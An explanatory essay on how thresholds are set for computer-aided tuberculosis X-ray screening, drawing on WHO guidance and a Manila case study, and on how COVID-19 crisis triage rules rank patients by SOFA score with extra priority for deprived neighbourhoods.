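Computer-aided detection (CAD) software checks a chest X-ray for signs of tuberculosis and gives it an abnormality score, from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1. This is a raw score, not a probability like the clinic's risk score in the two-district example. People who score above the threshold give sputum for a laboratory test, usually Xpert, which detects the bacterium's genetic material. CAD appeals most where radiologists are scarce.

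The World Health Organization (WHO) said in 2021 that programmes may use CAD in place of human readers for people aged 15 or over. The recommendation covers screening, which looks for disease in people who may feel well, and triage, which sorts patients who come to a clinic with symptoms. It is conditional, and WHO rated the evidence as low-certainty.

WHO called it essential to choose a threshold for each setting and population, because accuracy had varied substantially between settings even with the same software at the same threshold. Cases found in the community tend to be milder than those found in clinics and harder to see on an X-ray. HIV makes the typical lung cavities less common. Smoking and other lung diseases change how the lungs of people without tuberculosis look. The proportion of people with tuberculosis also differs between settings, which affects referrals as described earlier.

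WHO calls choosing a local threshold "calibration". This differs from calibrating a risk score, because it changes only the threshold, not the abnormality score.

### Choosing a threshold from local data

WHO and its tropical-disease research programme, TDR, published a toolkit for this in April 2021, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*. Programmes that use it follow five steps.

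1. It defines who will have X-rays and why. Records from a tuberculosis clinic are no guide to screening in a market, so the two uses need separate studies.
2. It gives everyone in the study both an X-ray and a sputum test, whatever their score or symptoms. Otherwise nobody could count the cases that a high threshold misses.
3. It enrols enough people. Estimating a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points takes 138 people with tuberculosis. That means enrolling 6,900 people where 2% have the disease and 27,600 where 0.5% do.
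4. It enters the scores, test results, local prevalence and cost of a test into an online tool, which calculates the sensitivity, false-positive rate, missed cases and cost at every possible threshold.
5. It chooses a threshold. The tool can't do this, because the choice depends on the aims of the screening and on what cost the programme finds acceptable.

WHO assumes a price of $13 a test, so the sputum tests alone would cost about $90,000 in the first of those populations and $360,000 in the second. A cheaper design uses stored X-rays from 138 people known to have tuberculosis and 138 known not to have it, but this sample may not resemble the people the programme will screen. Setting separate thresholds for people with HIV, people over 55 or people who have had tuberculosis before would require a separate sample for each group.

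Many programmes can't do all this before they start. The Stop TB Partnership, a UN-hosted organisation, describes four strategies in *Screening and Triage for TB using Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Technology*.

| Strategy | What the programme does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Set and forget | Takes a threshold from the maker, the literature or past experience and keeps it | Works only if local people resemble those behind the original figure |
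| Reactive adjustment | Starts the same way, then moves the threshold when too many cases turn up below it or too few tests are positive | Staff learn of cases below the threshold only if they test some people for other reasons |
| Iterative calibration | Sets a target, tests a sample, adjusts the threshold, and repeats with the pooled data until it meets the target | Needs statistical skill, and the early rounds run on a rough threshold |
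| Full study | Follows the WHO toolkit | Needs research staff, time and many tests |

"Set and forget" is the only one of the four approaches that a programme with no data and no statistician can carry out, but the guide does not generally recommend it. In iterative calibration, the target can be a sensitivity or a proportion of tests saved. The choice changes what the programme promises the people it screens, because a sensitivity target limits how many cases it misses, while a target for tests saved limits how much it spends.

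### How a software update moves the threshold

The same threshold can also mean different things in different versions of the software. Stop TB Partnership's training module *Introduction to Threshold Selection* gives preliminary results for two versions of CAD4TB, which is made by the Dutch company Delft Imaging. "Tests saved" means the sputum tests avoided compared with testing everyone.

| Threshold | Sensitivity, version 6 | Sensitivity, version 7 | Tests saved, version 6 | Tests saved, version 7 |
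|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97% | 90% | 30% | 52% |
| 60 | 92% | 88% | 43% | 55% |
| 70 | 80% | 85% | 55% | 59% |

A programme that kept its threshold at 50 through the update would go from missing 3 cases in every 100 to missing 10. Its managers might well be pleased, because the laboratory would have about a third less work and the share of positive tests would rise by about a third. At a threshold of 70, the update would instead reduce missed cases from 20 in every 100 to 15. Version 7 is more accurate, but a programme needs to choose a new threshold to decide how to use that accuracy.

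Scores from another product, the South Korean Lunit INSIGHT CXR, rose instead. Codlin, Vo and colleagues compared versions of it on X-rays from Ho Chi Minh City in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (2025). The median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61, according to *Beyond overall accuracy*, a review by Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026). Keeping the old threshold would have raised the false-positive rate from 54% to 77%. With a new threshold that restored 90% sensitivity, the new version was not significantly better than the old one. A programme that installed the update but kept its old threshold could therefore have overloaded its laboratory for no clear benefit.

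Thresholds also transfer poorly between products. *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* (Codlin, Dao and colleagues, 2021) reports the threshold at which each product matched an experienced reader's sensitivity of 95.5%. It was 3 out of 100 for Lunit's software, 47 for CAD4TB and 83 for JF CXR-1.

### Choosing a threshold in Manila

Tondo, the largest district of Manila, has about 654,000 residents, a third of them in extreme poverty. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) began screening residents from an X-ray truck in May 2022 and added version 7 of CAD4TB that autumn. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project chose its threshold without a full study.

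Before the software arrived, radiologists on site referred 35% of 641 people for a sputum test. Staff ran the same X-rays through the software and found that it would refer the same share at a threshold of 27. They started at 25, to miss fewer cases. Each day the laboratory could take 30 referrals and the truck screened up to 87 people, so the project could not refer more than about 35%.

| Threshold | In use | People screened | Referred by score | Tests positive | Cases per 100 screened |
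|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Two weeks | 88 | 37.5% | 6.2% | 2.3 |
| 28 | Nearly eight months | 7,994 | 32.6% | 15.2% | 4.9 |
| 32 | July–October 2023 | 5,658 | 24.7% | 17.4% | 4.2 |

The first threshold sent the laboratory more referrals than it could handle, so the team raised it to 28. The team later raised it again, to 32, although referrals were by then within the limit and the project had paid for two more testing machines and two technicians. Of the 2,218 tests on people who scored 28 or more, 402 were on people who scored below 32, and those tests found 7 of the 340 cases. The team decided that a test with a 1.7% chance of finding tuberculosis was not worth doing. At WHO's price of $13 per test, the 402 tests would cost about $5,200, or $750 for each case found.

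Carnimeo and colleagues contrast this with the maker's recommended threshold, which they give as 60. That threshold would have avoided 1,579 tests but missed 88 of the 340 cases (26%), which the team considered unacceptable. The number missed might have been smaller in practice, because anyone with symptoms gave sputum whatever their score. But the 340 cases include only people who scored 28 or more. The project did not test people with low scores and no symptoms, so it could not tell how many cases it missed among them.

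Most of the drop in yield from 4.9 to 4.2 cases per 100 people must have a cause other than the last increase, because losing 7 cases in 340 would have lowered the yield only to about 4.8. The truck kept moving between neighbourhoods, and some may have had less tuberculosis than others.

The method needed little more than a spreadsheet and regular contact with the city's laboratories. Interviews with ten health workers and five managers and officials suggest that staff resisted lower sensitivity at first, but came to accept the method when they saw how few cases lay just above the old threshold. A radiologist could still override the software and refer someone with a low score.

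Some staff also reasoned that people whom screening missed would come back when their symptoms got worse. This argument is weak in Tondo because many residents, such as port workers, soon move away, which is why other staff wanted quick test results. An infectious person can also spread the disease in crowded housing before returning. The researchers did not interview any of the residents who bore this risk.

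### The same software in different countries and patients

One study that Chen and colleagues review compared five products in seven countries: India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam. It included 3,927 adults who had come to clinics after coughing for at least two weeks, 23% of whom had tuberculosis. For each product, the researchers found the threshold that gave 90% sensitivity overall, then checked how the product performed at that threshold in each country. They compared the results with WHO's target for a triage test of at least 90% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of at most 30%.

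Three of the five products met the target overall. CAD4TB version 7 did best, with a false-positive rate of 26% at a threshold of 36. But at that threshold, its sensitivity ranged from 80% in Tanzania to 95.5% in the best country. Giving each country its own threshold brought sensitivity to 90% everywhere, but raised the false-positive rate in Tanzania to 52%. With these thresholds, the rate was between 19% and 23% in Vietnam, South Africa and Madagascar. The researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same patients, so programmes should expect somewhat worse results with new patients.

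*Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis* (Scott, Perumal and colleagues, 2025) tested the same version of CAD4TB outside clinics. It pooled five community screening studies from South Africa and compared 501 people who had tuberculosis with 938 who did not. A threshold of 36 had found 93% of cases in South African clinics, but in these communities even a threshold of 24 found only 76%. Finding 90% required a threshold of 5, and no threshold met WHO's target.

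They also modelled the cost of each threshold in a population of 10,000 people, 100 of them with tuberculosis. Even testing everyone would find only 65 of the 100, because a single sputum test misses some cases.

| Who gets a sputum test | Sensitivity of the X-ray step | False-positive rate | Tests | Cases found | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | – | – | 10,000 | 65 | $305,000 |
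| Score of 5 or more | 90% | 55% | 5,545 | 59 | $220,000 |
| Score of 24 or more | 76% | 29% | 2,987 | 50 | $146,000 |
| Score of 50 or more | 62% | 10% | 1,082 | 40 | $89,000 |

Scott and colleagues give the manufacturer's threshold for version 7 as 50, but Carnimeo and colleagues give it as 60. A programme that wanted to adopt that threshold and leave it unchanged would first have to find out which figure is correct.

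The software was also worse at distinguishing people with tuberculosis from people without it in some groups. Among people with HIV, a randomly chosen person with tuberculosis scored higher than a randomly chosen person without it 76% of the time, compared with 85% among people without HIV. The figures were 76% for people over 55 and 85% for younger people, and 77% for people who had had tuberculosis before and 84% for those who had not.

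A separate threshold can change which errors such a group suffers, but it can't restore the lost accuracy. In the seven-country comparison, CAD4TB missed more cases among people with HIV, and a threshold low enough to find 90% of cases in this group had a false-positive rate of 54%. Scars from earlier tuberculosis raise the scores of healthy people. Raising the threshold for people who have had tuberculosis would spare healthy people needless tests, but it would also miss some people whose disease had returned. Chen and colleagues think that comparing new X-rays with old ones may work better. For people with HIV who have symptoms or are seriously ill, they would not let the software decide who gets tested, so a low score could not rule out a test.

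### Equal sensitivity or equal risk

Local thresholds are often defended as a way to apply one standard everywhere, but that standard depends on the target used to set them. The seven-country thresholds equalised sensitivity and Manila's first threshold copied the radiologists' referral rate, and neither target amounts to a single risk standard.

Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, aimed for equal risk across groups defined by age and sex. They screened 52,835 people in Uganda with an Indian product, qXR, and worked out the score in each group at which about 2% of people would test positive for tuberculosis. The score was 0.47 for men under 40, 0.53 for older men, 0.52 for women under 40 and 0.89 for older women. A young man who scored 0.5 would be tested but an older woman who scored 0.8 would not, because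 her risk was lower.

With the same false-positive rate of 3.9%, the four thresholds found slightly more cases than a single threshold, 76.9% compared with 75.0%. Relaxing the risk standard from 2% to 1%, so that the programme accepts 100 tests for one positive result at the margin instead of 50, raised sensitivity to 85.1%. Paying for more tests thus raised sensitivity about four times as much as fitting the threshold to age and sex. The study did not test people who scored below 0.1, so these sensitivities assume that one in 1,000 of them had tuberculosis. If three in 1,000 had it, all the sensitivities would be lower, but the pattern would be much the same.

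### When the test budget sets the threshold

CAD4TB can find the same share of tuberculosis cases with a threshold of 36 in a clinic and 5 in a community, so a high threshold doesn't prove that a programme has accepted a lower standard. Judging that requires knowing how likely tuberculosis is in the people just below the threshold. Suppose two programmes use the same software on similar people, but one tests everyone whose risk is at least 1% and the other only those whose risk is at least 4%. The second has a stricter rule for the same patient, most likely because of money.

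Guidance to programmes treats different thresholds at different sites as normal. The Stop TB Partnership module gives an example of 15 people, three of whom have tuberculosis. A programme with no limit on tests sets the threshold at 35 and finds all three with seven tests. A programme that wants to save on tests sets it at 75 and finds one. The Partnership's longer guide says that the project budget usually limits the number of tests in large community programmes, whereas immigration screening requires a very high sensitivity. The guide doesn't explain this difference. Countries that screen immigrants can generally afford the tests and want to protect their own residents, but a missed case in Tondo is at least as dangerous to the neighbours.

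Still, a manager with a fixed budget and many unscreened neighbourhoods would be right to choose the higher threshold. For $220,000, Scott and colleagues' model programme can screen 10,000 people with a threshold of 5 and find 59 cases. At the same costs per person, it could instead screen about 24,700 people with a threshold of 50 and find about 100. The higher threshold misses 60% of cases among the people screened, but the lower one leaves 14,700 more people with no screening at all. WHO also says in its summary of the evidence that CAD could make access fairer by bringing X-ray screening to places that have no one to read the images.

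This defence holds only while there are more people to reach at a similar cost. In a prison or a single village, everyone may already have had an X-ray, so a higher threshold would only reduce the number of cases found. The defence also leaves out the people whom an undiagnosed patient goes on to infect. Scott and colleagues did not count them, and doing so would favour a lower threshold. However, some of the missed cases may infect fewer people. A threshold of 10 found 41 of the 44 people who were probably infectious, a better rate than for cases in general, though 44 is a small number.

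The defence also depends on treating the budget as fixed. As in the malaria calculation for Burkina Faso, a price can put a poor patient below the threshold. The manager in Tondo who gives the 30 daily tests to the people at highest risk is using them well, but whoever set the limit at 30 has accepted a lower standard for Tondo than a richer city would accept for itself, and can't justify that by pointing to the software or to local conditions. MSF showed that the limit could change by buying the two machines.

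The evidence that poorer programmes miss more cases for this reason comes from guidance, models and single projects, not from a survey of the thresholds countries use. Tondo itself ended up with a threshold about half the maker's. A poor programme with outside money and staff who can analyse their own results may do better than a richer one that keeps the default.

### Vendor, programme or funder

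WHO leaves the choice of threshold to national tuberculosis programmes and others who run the screening. In practice they share it with the software vendor, which supplies the default and decides when a new version will change the scores. Codlin, Dao and colleagues note that some products also select the threshold automatically and adjust it as sputum results come in. That may suit a programme without a statistician, but the vendor has then also chosen how to weigh a missed case against a wasted test, perhaps without telling anyone.

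The vendor has the weakest claim of the three to set the threshold. It knows the software but not the laboratory's capacity or the other uses for the money, and it doesn't answer to the people the programme screens. Its influence is greatest over the weakest programmes, because they lack the means to replace its default threshold.

The funder's influence is harder to see because the grant agreement may never mention a score. A donor who pays for 1,000 tests per 10,000 people has nearly chosen a threshold of 50 in a population like Scott and colleagues' South African one. Before settling the budget, the donor could ask the programme how many more cases the next 1,000 tests would find. In Manila, MSF both funded and ran the programme, and it worked out the limit on referrals with the city's health department, so the people who chose the threshold could also buy more tests. A national programme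 that depends on several donors may have no one who can do both.

Chen and colleagues argue that affected communities should help decide what level of performance is acceptable. Residents of Tondo could say whether they would rather have the truck visit more streets or miss fewer people on each street, even though they could not be expected to choose between thresholds of 28 and 32. Their answer would largely determine the threshold.

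## Intensive-care triage in COVID-19 and extra priority for poor neighbourhoods

The tuberculosis project in Manila could buy two more machines when it needed more tests, but a hospital that runs short of ventilators in a pandemic may have to compete with every other hospital to buy them. Crisis standards of care are rules for deciding who gets a ventilator or an intensive-care bed when there are not enough. As COVID-19 spread in 2020, American states and hospitals wrote or revised such rules, and some ethicists proposed giving extra priority to patients from poor neighbourhoods. The stakes are higher than in screening because a patient who loses a ventilator to someone else will usually die.

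### How the aim changes in a crisis

An intensive-care unit normally takes patients in order of arrival or treats the sickest first. Under crisis standards, it tries to save as many lives as possible among everyone who needs care. It may give a ventilator to someone with an 80% chance of surviving instead of someone who arrived earlier but has a 20% chance. The shortage changes the aim of triage as well as the threshold, whereas in the cholera and tuberculosis rules context changed only the threshold.

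The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021), a model policy for hospitals, sets two conditions for starting triage. Demand must exceed, or be about to exceed, critical-care capacity even though the hospital has expanded that capacity as far as it can. Determined efforts to transfer patients to other hospitals in the region must also have failed. In the United States, a state government normally declares crisis standards in force, and hospitals then apply them.

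Under the Pittsburgh policy, a triage officer, rather than the doctors treating the patient, decides who gets a bed. The officer, usually a physician from intensive care or emergency medicine, gives each patient a priority score from 1 to 8, and patients with the lowest scores get beds first. The policy rules no one out in advance because of diagnosis or age, so the number of beds determines how far down the list the hospital can go. The triage team also reassesses patients already on ventilators and withdraws ventilation from those who have deteriorated so much that they are very unlikely to survive.

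### How states divide the SOFA score

Nearly all crisis standards estimate the chance of survival with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA). It gives 0 to 4 points for failure in each of six organ systems (lungs, circulation, kidneys, liver, blood clotting and brain), for a total of 0 to 24. A higher score means a lower chance of survival, so a patient needs a score below the threshold to get a ventilator.

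States group the scores into priority tiers. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care through simulation* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) lists the tiers in New York's 2015 guidelines and Colorado's December 2020 guidelines. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) lists the tiers in two widely imitated frameworks from Pennsylvania and Maryland.

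| Priority | New York | Colorado | Pennsylvania | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0–7 | 0–5 | 0–5 | 0–8 |
| Second | 8–11 | 6–9 | 6–8 | 9–11 |
| Third | 12–24 | 10–12 | 9–11 | 12–14 |
| Fourth | – | 13–24 | 12–24 | 15–24 |

A patient with a score of 7 would be in the first tier in New York but the second in Colorado. Colorado also added points for chronic illness and age, while New York used the SOFA score alone. Both states broke ties by lottery. The tiers only rank patients, and the supply of ventilators sets the threshold for treatment. In a severe shortage, a hospital can treat only the first tier, and in a mild one, everyone except the last.

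If tiers are wide, a rule meant to save the most lives can become a lottery for most patients. Herington and colleagues studied 3,707 admissions in which adults went on a ventilator in the Rochester area of New York State, and 86% of the patients had a score of 7 or less. If there were ventilators for only half of the patients, hospitals following the New York rule would turn away everyone with a higher score and draw lots among the rest, who would each have a 58% chance of getting one. But wide tiers may still be reasonable, because a difference of one or two points may mean very little. As Miller and colleagues note, SOFA scores can change within hours, and critics have found that they predict death poorly in COVID-19.

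### Whether a worse crisis justifies less priority for the worst-off

Crisis standards are based on the assumption that a society can give priority to the worst-off only in good times. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) turns this assumption into a mathematical theory in which the criterion a society uses depends on its overall welfare.

They show that a simple switch between two criteria can contradict itself. Suppose a planner maximises average survival when welfare is below 40% and helps the worst-off when it is above. She has one ventilator and two patients. The ventilator would raise a frail patient's chance of survival from 10% to 20%, or a strong patient's from 50% to 100%. If she gives it to the strong patient, average survival is 55%, which is above the threshold, so by her own rule she should have helped the frail patient. If she gives it to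 the frail patient, the worst-off person has a 20% chance, which is below the threshold, so she should have maximised average survival by giving it to the strong patient.

Echenique and colleagues avoid the contradiction by requiring the level of welfare that selects the criterion to match the level that the criterion produces. In their simplest example, m is the average chance of survival, w is the lowest chance anyone has, and welfare v satisfies

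v = (1 − v) × m + v × w, which gives v = m / (1 + m − w).

The higher the welfare, the more weight the worst-off patient gets. The table applies the formula to 100 patients and 50 ventilators, using the same survival chances as above.

| | 10 frail patients | 30 frail patients |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survivors, strong patients first | 71 | 63 |
| Expected survivors, frail patients first | 67 | 51 |
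| Welfare, strong patients first | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Welfare, frail patients first | 0.46 | 0.39 |

With 10 frail patients, treating them first saves four fewer lives than treating the strong patients first, but still gives higher welfare. With 30, it saves twelve fewer, and the planner should treat the strong patients first. Having fewer ventilators also strengthens the case for treating the strong patients first.

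The theory shows that a criterion can shift with circumstances and remain consistent, but it doesn't show which way it should shift. Echenique and colleagues also work out the opposite case, in which priority for the worst-off grows as welfare falls. They give the example of Indonesia, which directed scholarships to its poorest pupils during the Asian financial crisis of 1997. Similarly, a government may vaccinate the most vulnerable first early in a pandemic, when few people are immune. For triage, they argue that the worst-off should get less priority as welfare falls, because inequality is tolerable for the sake of survival but not in times of abundance. The theorem doesn't justify that premise.

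The formula's results also depend on the population it is applied to. If each hospital applied it to its own patients, a hospital with many frail patients would be quicker to stop giving them priority than one with few. Frailty often goes with poverty, so the poor could lose priority at the hospitals where most of them are treated. Echenique and colleagues mean the formula for a whole society, but a hospital that cannot transfer its patients has to decide among the people it has. Their model also defines the worst-off as the patients least likely to survive, whether or not they are poor, while extra priority for poor neighbourhoods rests on a different definition.

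### Equal scores and unequal survival

Miller and colleagues tested whether a given SOFA score corresponds to the same risk of death in Black and White patients. They used records of 111,885 admissions to intensive care at 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015, of which 16,688 were of Black patients. The median score was 4 in both groups. But among patients whose scores would have placed them in the first tier under Pennsylvania's triage rules, 2.7% of Black patients died, compared with 3.8% of White patients. The gap was also 1.1 percentage points in the first tiers defined by New York and Maryland. The score's kidney component may be partly responsible, because it uses creatinine, a waste product in the blood that tends to be higher in Black patients than in White patients with equally good kidney function.

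To estimate how many Black patients the tiers gave too low a priority, Miller and colleagues raised the SOFA threshold for Black patients until those who qualified had the same odds of death, adjusted for hospital, as the White patients who qualified. The threshold had to rise by two points. In a severe shortage, 2,601 more admissions of Black patients (15.6%) would then have qualified under Pennsylvania's tiers, 1,501 (9.0%) under New York's and 1,086 (6.5%) under Maryland's.

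Those numbers probably overstate the misplacement. The 2,601 are all the Black patients who scored 6 or 7. Subtracting one tier from another in Miller and colleagues' results shows that 9.4% of them died, compared with 11.1% of White patients with the same scores, so their risk was about 15% lower. Among White patients who scored 8, 16.6% died, which suggests that each extra SOFA point in this range raises the risk by roughly 30%. A single risk standard would therefore move the threshold for Black patients by well under one point. Miller and colleagues' method moves it by two points because it equalises the average risk of everyone who qualifies. As in the example of the two districts, that average depends on the mix of risks below the threshold as well as on how well the score is calibrated. These are crude death rates, and the gap in the first tier was somewhat wider after adjustment for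 hospital, but the adjustment is unlikely to explain the whole difference between a shift of under one point and a shift of two.

The score is still miscalibrated, and an error of half a point can decide who gets the last ventilator. It's less clear that the same error occurs in COVID-19, because Miller and colleagues studied patients who fell ill before the pandemic, and early reports found similar survival among Black and White patients in hospital with the virus.

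Results also vary between hospitals. OR Manager, a trade publication, summarises a study led from Boston in which six hospitals scored 498 intensive-care patients in advance, in case they had to ration care. The scoring put 15.2% of Black patients in the lowest priority group, compared with 8.1% of other patients. But in the Rochester data, Black patients had slightly lower SOFA scores than White patients when they went on a ventilator, which would have favoured them in triage.

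Replacing the score is the most direct remedy. Colorado adopted a modified SOFA in 2021 to reduce the bias it attributed to creatinine. The University of Pittsburgh now prefers another score, LAPS2, which it considers more accurate and better calibrated for racial minorities. A better score removes the need for a separate threshold for Black patients. Such a threshold would face major legal and political barriers in the United States, according to the Pittsburgh policy.

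### One point for a poor neighbourhood

Even a perfectly calibrated score would give many poor patients lower priority, because they arrive with more heart failure and kidney disease and are less likely to survive. In *Point*, White, Lo and Peek argue that triage by prognosis alone would therefore worsen the disparities that the pandemic had already exposed.

In December 2020 the physicians Douglas White and Bernard Lo proposed a correction factor that gives people in highly deprived neighbourhoods extra priority by taking one point off their triage score. The Pittsburgh policy adopts this correction and suggests using the Area Deprivation Index, which combines 17 census measures of income, education, housing and employment into a score from 1 to 10 for areas of about 1,500 people. The triage team enters the patient's address, which takes less than a minute, and subtracts the point if the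 area scores 8, 9 or 10.

The table shows how this works for four imaginary patients, using the version of the Pittsburgh rules that Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) programmed for *Simulating crisis triage*. This version also subtracts a point for essential workers and adds four points for patients with a severe chronic illness.

| Patient | SOFA score | Points for SOFA | Adjustment | Priority score |
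|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office worker, well-off area | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Retired teacher, well-off area | 7 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Retired cleaner, deprived area | 7 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Bus driver, deprived area | 10 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The cleaner goes ahead of the teacher, who is equally ill, and ties with the office worker, who is less ill. Age then breaks the tie, or a lottery does if they are still tied. For residents of deprived areas, the SOFA threshold for a priority score of 1 has in effect risen from 5 to 8.

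One point is worth more at some levels of illness than at others. In Miller and colleagues' data, about 4% of patients in Pennsylvania's first tier died, 12% in the second, 24% in the third and 50% in the fourth. If anyone refused intensive care would die, treating a second-tier patient instead of a first-tier one would save about 0.09 fewer lives on average, while treating a fourth-tier patient instead of a third-tier one would save about 0.25 fewer. In terms of the priority weights discussed earlier, the point is equivalent to giving a poor patient's survival 1.1 times the usual weight in the first case and 1.5 times in the second. It is hard to think of a moral reason for that difference, which comes only from where the tiers begin and end. A policy could avoid it by choosing a weight and applying it to each patient's estimated chance of survival.

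The Pittsburgh policy gives two justifications for the point: poor patients arrive sicker because of unjust living conditions, and existing scores overestimate the risk of death for Black patients. If a hospital switches to a better-calibrated score, only the moral argument about living conditions remains.

### Address at the bedside

Hick and Hanfling (2021), in *Social Factors and Critical Care Triage*, accept that deprived areas should get more help but oppose using a patient's address to allocate ventilators. They would use the deprivation index to send testing, vaccines and early treatment there. A vaccination site in a deprived area helps the whole community, even if some of its users are well off. But a ventilator goes to one person, and the point for address could give it to a prosperous resident of a poor area ahead of someone a few blocks away who is poorer and in worse health.

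Hick and Hanfling also object to White and Lo's example patients, whose descriptions included "Black" and "drives elderly and disabled patients to their medical appointments". They think a triage team should never see such details, because they could lead to bias. They also question the priority for essential workers. Minnesota gave health workers no priority for intensive care, because it was hard to verify that they had caught the virus at work and uncertain whether they would recover in time to help.

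In a reply published with the letter, White and Lo argue that triage already depends on probabilities that are wrong about individuals. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 75% chance of dying and a hospital withholds treatment from all of them, 25 people who would have lived are denied treatment. White and Lo see no reason for doctors to accept such errors about survival but reject them about disadvantage. They add that they are trying to reduce the effect of present-day unfairness on who survives the pandemic, not to make up for historical wrongs.

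The comparison with survival scores is only partly convincing. Researchers can check a survival score against deaths and report how often it is wrong, as Miller and colleagues did. To check address as a proxy for disadvantage, they would need to know how many residents of high-scoring areas are disadvantaged and how many disadvantaged people live elsewhere. White and Lo's argument justifies using an imperfect proxy if its errors are known and tolerable, but it doesn't show that the Area Deprivation Index meets that condition.

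Hick and Hanfling's alternative, better testing and vaccination, may keep people out of intensive care later, but it does not help patients who already need a ventilator. Both sides could accept some intermediate measures. The US National Academies, for example, recommended using an index of social vulnerability in vaccine allocation to break ties between groups with equal priority. Miller and colleagues mention reserving some intensive-care beds for patients from disadvantaged areas and allocating both the reserved and the remaining beds by prognosis. A reserve would make the extra priority visible as a number of beds, though eligibility would still depend on patients' addresses.

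### The Rawlsian defence and its limits

Lively (2022), in *Adding a Correction Factor to The Allocation of Scarce Life-Saving Resources*, defends the point deduction with John Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. The deduction treats two equally ill patients differently, but it favours the less advantaged one. Lively also draws on the philosopher John Harris's idea of double jeopardy. Injustice makes a poor person more likely to become severely ill, and she is then denied a ventilator because of how ill she is.

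Rawls meant his principle for the basic institutions of a society, and it is uncertain how well it applies to two patients and one ventilator. The patient who does not get the ventilator will probably die, so it is hard to call her the more advantaged of the two. The double-jeopardy argument fits triage better because it concerns what the triage rule itself adds to an existing injustice. But it applies to anyone whom injustice has made ill, including people whose address gives them no extra priority. Lively accepts this and points out that the correction factor does not help a Black patient who suffers discrimination but lives in a better-off area.

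Lively accepts that giving patients from poor neighbourhoods extra priority might lead to more deaths, but argues that society is responsible for the policies that made some patients sicker. Holzer, Baumann and colleagues (2024), in *The role of social justice in triage guidelines*, report Vogelstein and Krishnamurthi's opposing argument that structural injustice does not justify every means of correcting it, especially when more people would die. Holzer and colleagues suggest that the answer may depend on whether triage is a single emergency or a recurring practice. One night's decisions have little effect on the structure of a society, but the same groups could be disadvantaged in every wave of an epidemic.

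The point deduction also has no effect in the places with the most poverty. Lively's example is Belle Glade in Florida, where one public hospital serves neighbourhoods that nearly all score 8 to 10. If every patient there gets a point off, the order of the list stays the same. Patients in such places are at a disadvantage compared with patients at other hospitals. During surges, hospitals in poor neighbourhoods filled up while private ones nearby still had beds. Lively therefore wants states to require hospitals to share patients, and cites a statewide transfer system in Arizona that greatly improved access to care for people of colour and rural residents. Unlike the point deduction, moving a patient to an empty bed doesn't take a place from anyone else.

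### An index that mostly measures house prices

Petterson (2023), in *Deciphering the Neighborhood Atlas Area Deprivation Index*, found that the index often can't identify deprived areas in expensive cities, though participants in the dispute over addresses assume it can. The index, which the University of Wisconsin publishes in its Neighborhood Atlas, is a weighted sum of 17 measures. The weights were designed for standardised measures, which express how many standard deviations an area is from the average. The Wisconsin researchers applied them to the original figures, so measures in dollars count for thousands of times more than measures in percentages.

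Petterson gives an example using the value of each measure that marks the most deprived 15% of areas.

| Measure | Value | Weight | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median home value | $96,800 | −0.0688 | −6,660 |
| Median household income | $36,854 | −0.0977 | −3,601 |
| Share of people in poverty | 0.21 | 0.0977 | 0.02 |

Home value and income make up 98.8% of the total. With these weights, a two-dollar increase in an area's median home value would more than cancel a rise in its poverty rate from zero to 100%. Petterson recalculated the index from census data without standardising, and his version had a correlation above 0.9999 with the published one. The correlation between the published index and a correctly standardised one was only about 0.72.

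The error hides poverty where land is expensive. The published index places nearly all of Washington, DC, in the least deprived 30% of the country and none of its areas in the most deprived 15%. Once the measures are standardised, 16% of its areas fall in that most deprived group. The share rises from 1.5% to 16% in California and falls from 30% to 13% in Kansas. The index also takes home values only from owner-occupied homes, so a few expensive houses can make a neighbourhood of poor renters look prosperous.

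These figures use national rankings, but the triage rule appears to use the Neighborhood Atlas's ten-point scale, which ranks areas within each state. On that scale, about three in ten areas of every state should score 8 or more, so California as a whole would not lose out to Kansas. The problem would remain within states, where a poor tenant in San Francisco could fail to qualify for the point while a homeowner in a cheap rural town qualified, even if the tenant had less money to live on.

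The Wisconsin researchers defend the index by citing nearly 1,000 peer-reviewed studies that used it. Petterson answers that almost any reasonable measure of deprivation would correlate with health, so those studies don't show that this one is correct. Gladish, Phillips and Rehkopf (2026), in *Estimation of Mortality via the Neighborhood Atlas and Reproducible Area Deprivation Indices*, report that the published index is still uncorrected and offer a replacement with standardised measures, updated weights and open code. The two versions differ by at least 20 points out of 100 in 26% of areas, and in those areas the corrected one is more closely related to life expectancy. Elsewhere they do about equally well. The published index tends to underestimate urban deprivation relative to rural, and the gap is widest in New York State.

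Petterson's finding weakens White and Lo's reply to Hick and Hanfling. White and Lo defended random misclassification, but this error consistently works against poor people in expensive cities, many of whom lived where COVID-19 rates were high. The finding does not refute the moral argument, because a hospital could keep the correction factor and change the index.

### Rules on paper and rules used on patients

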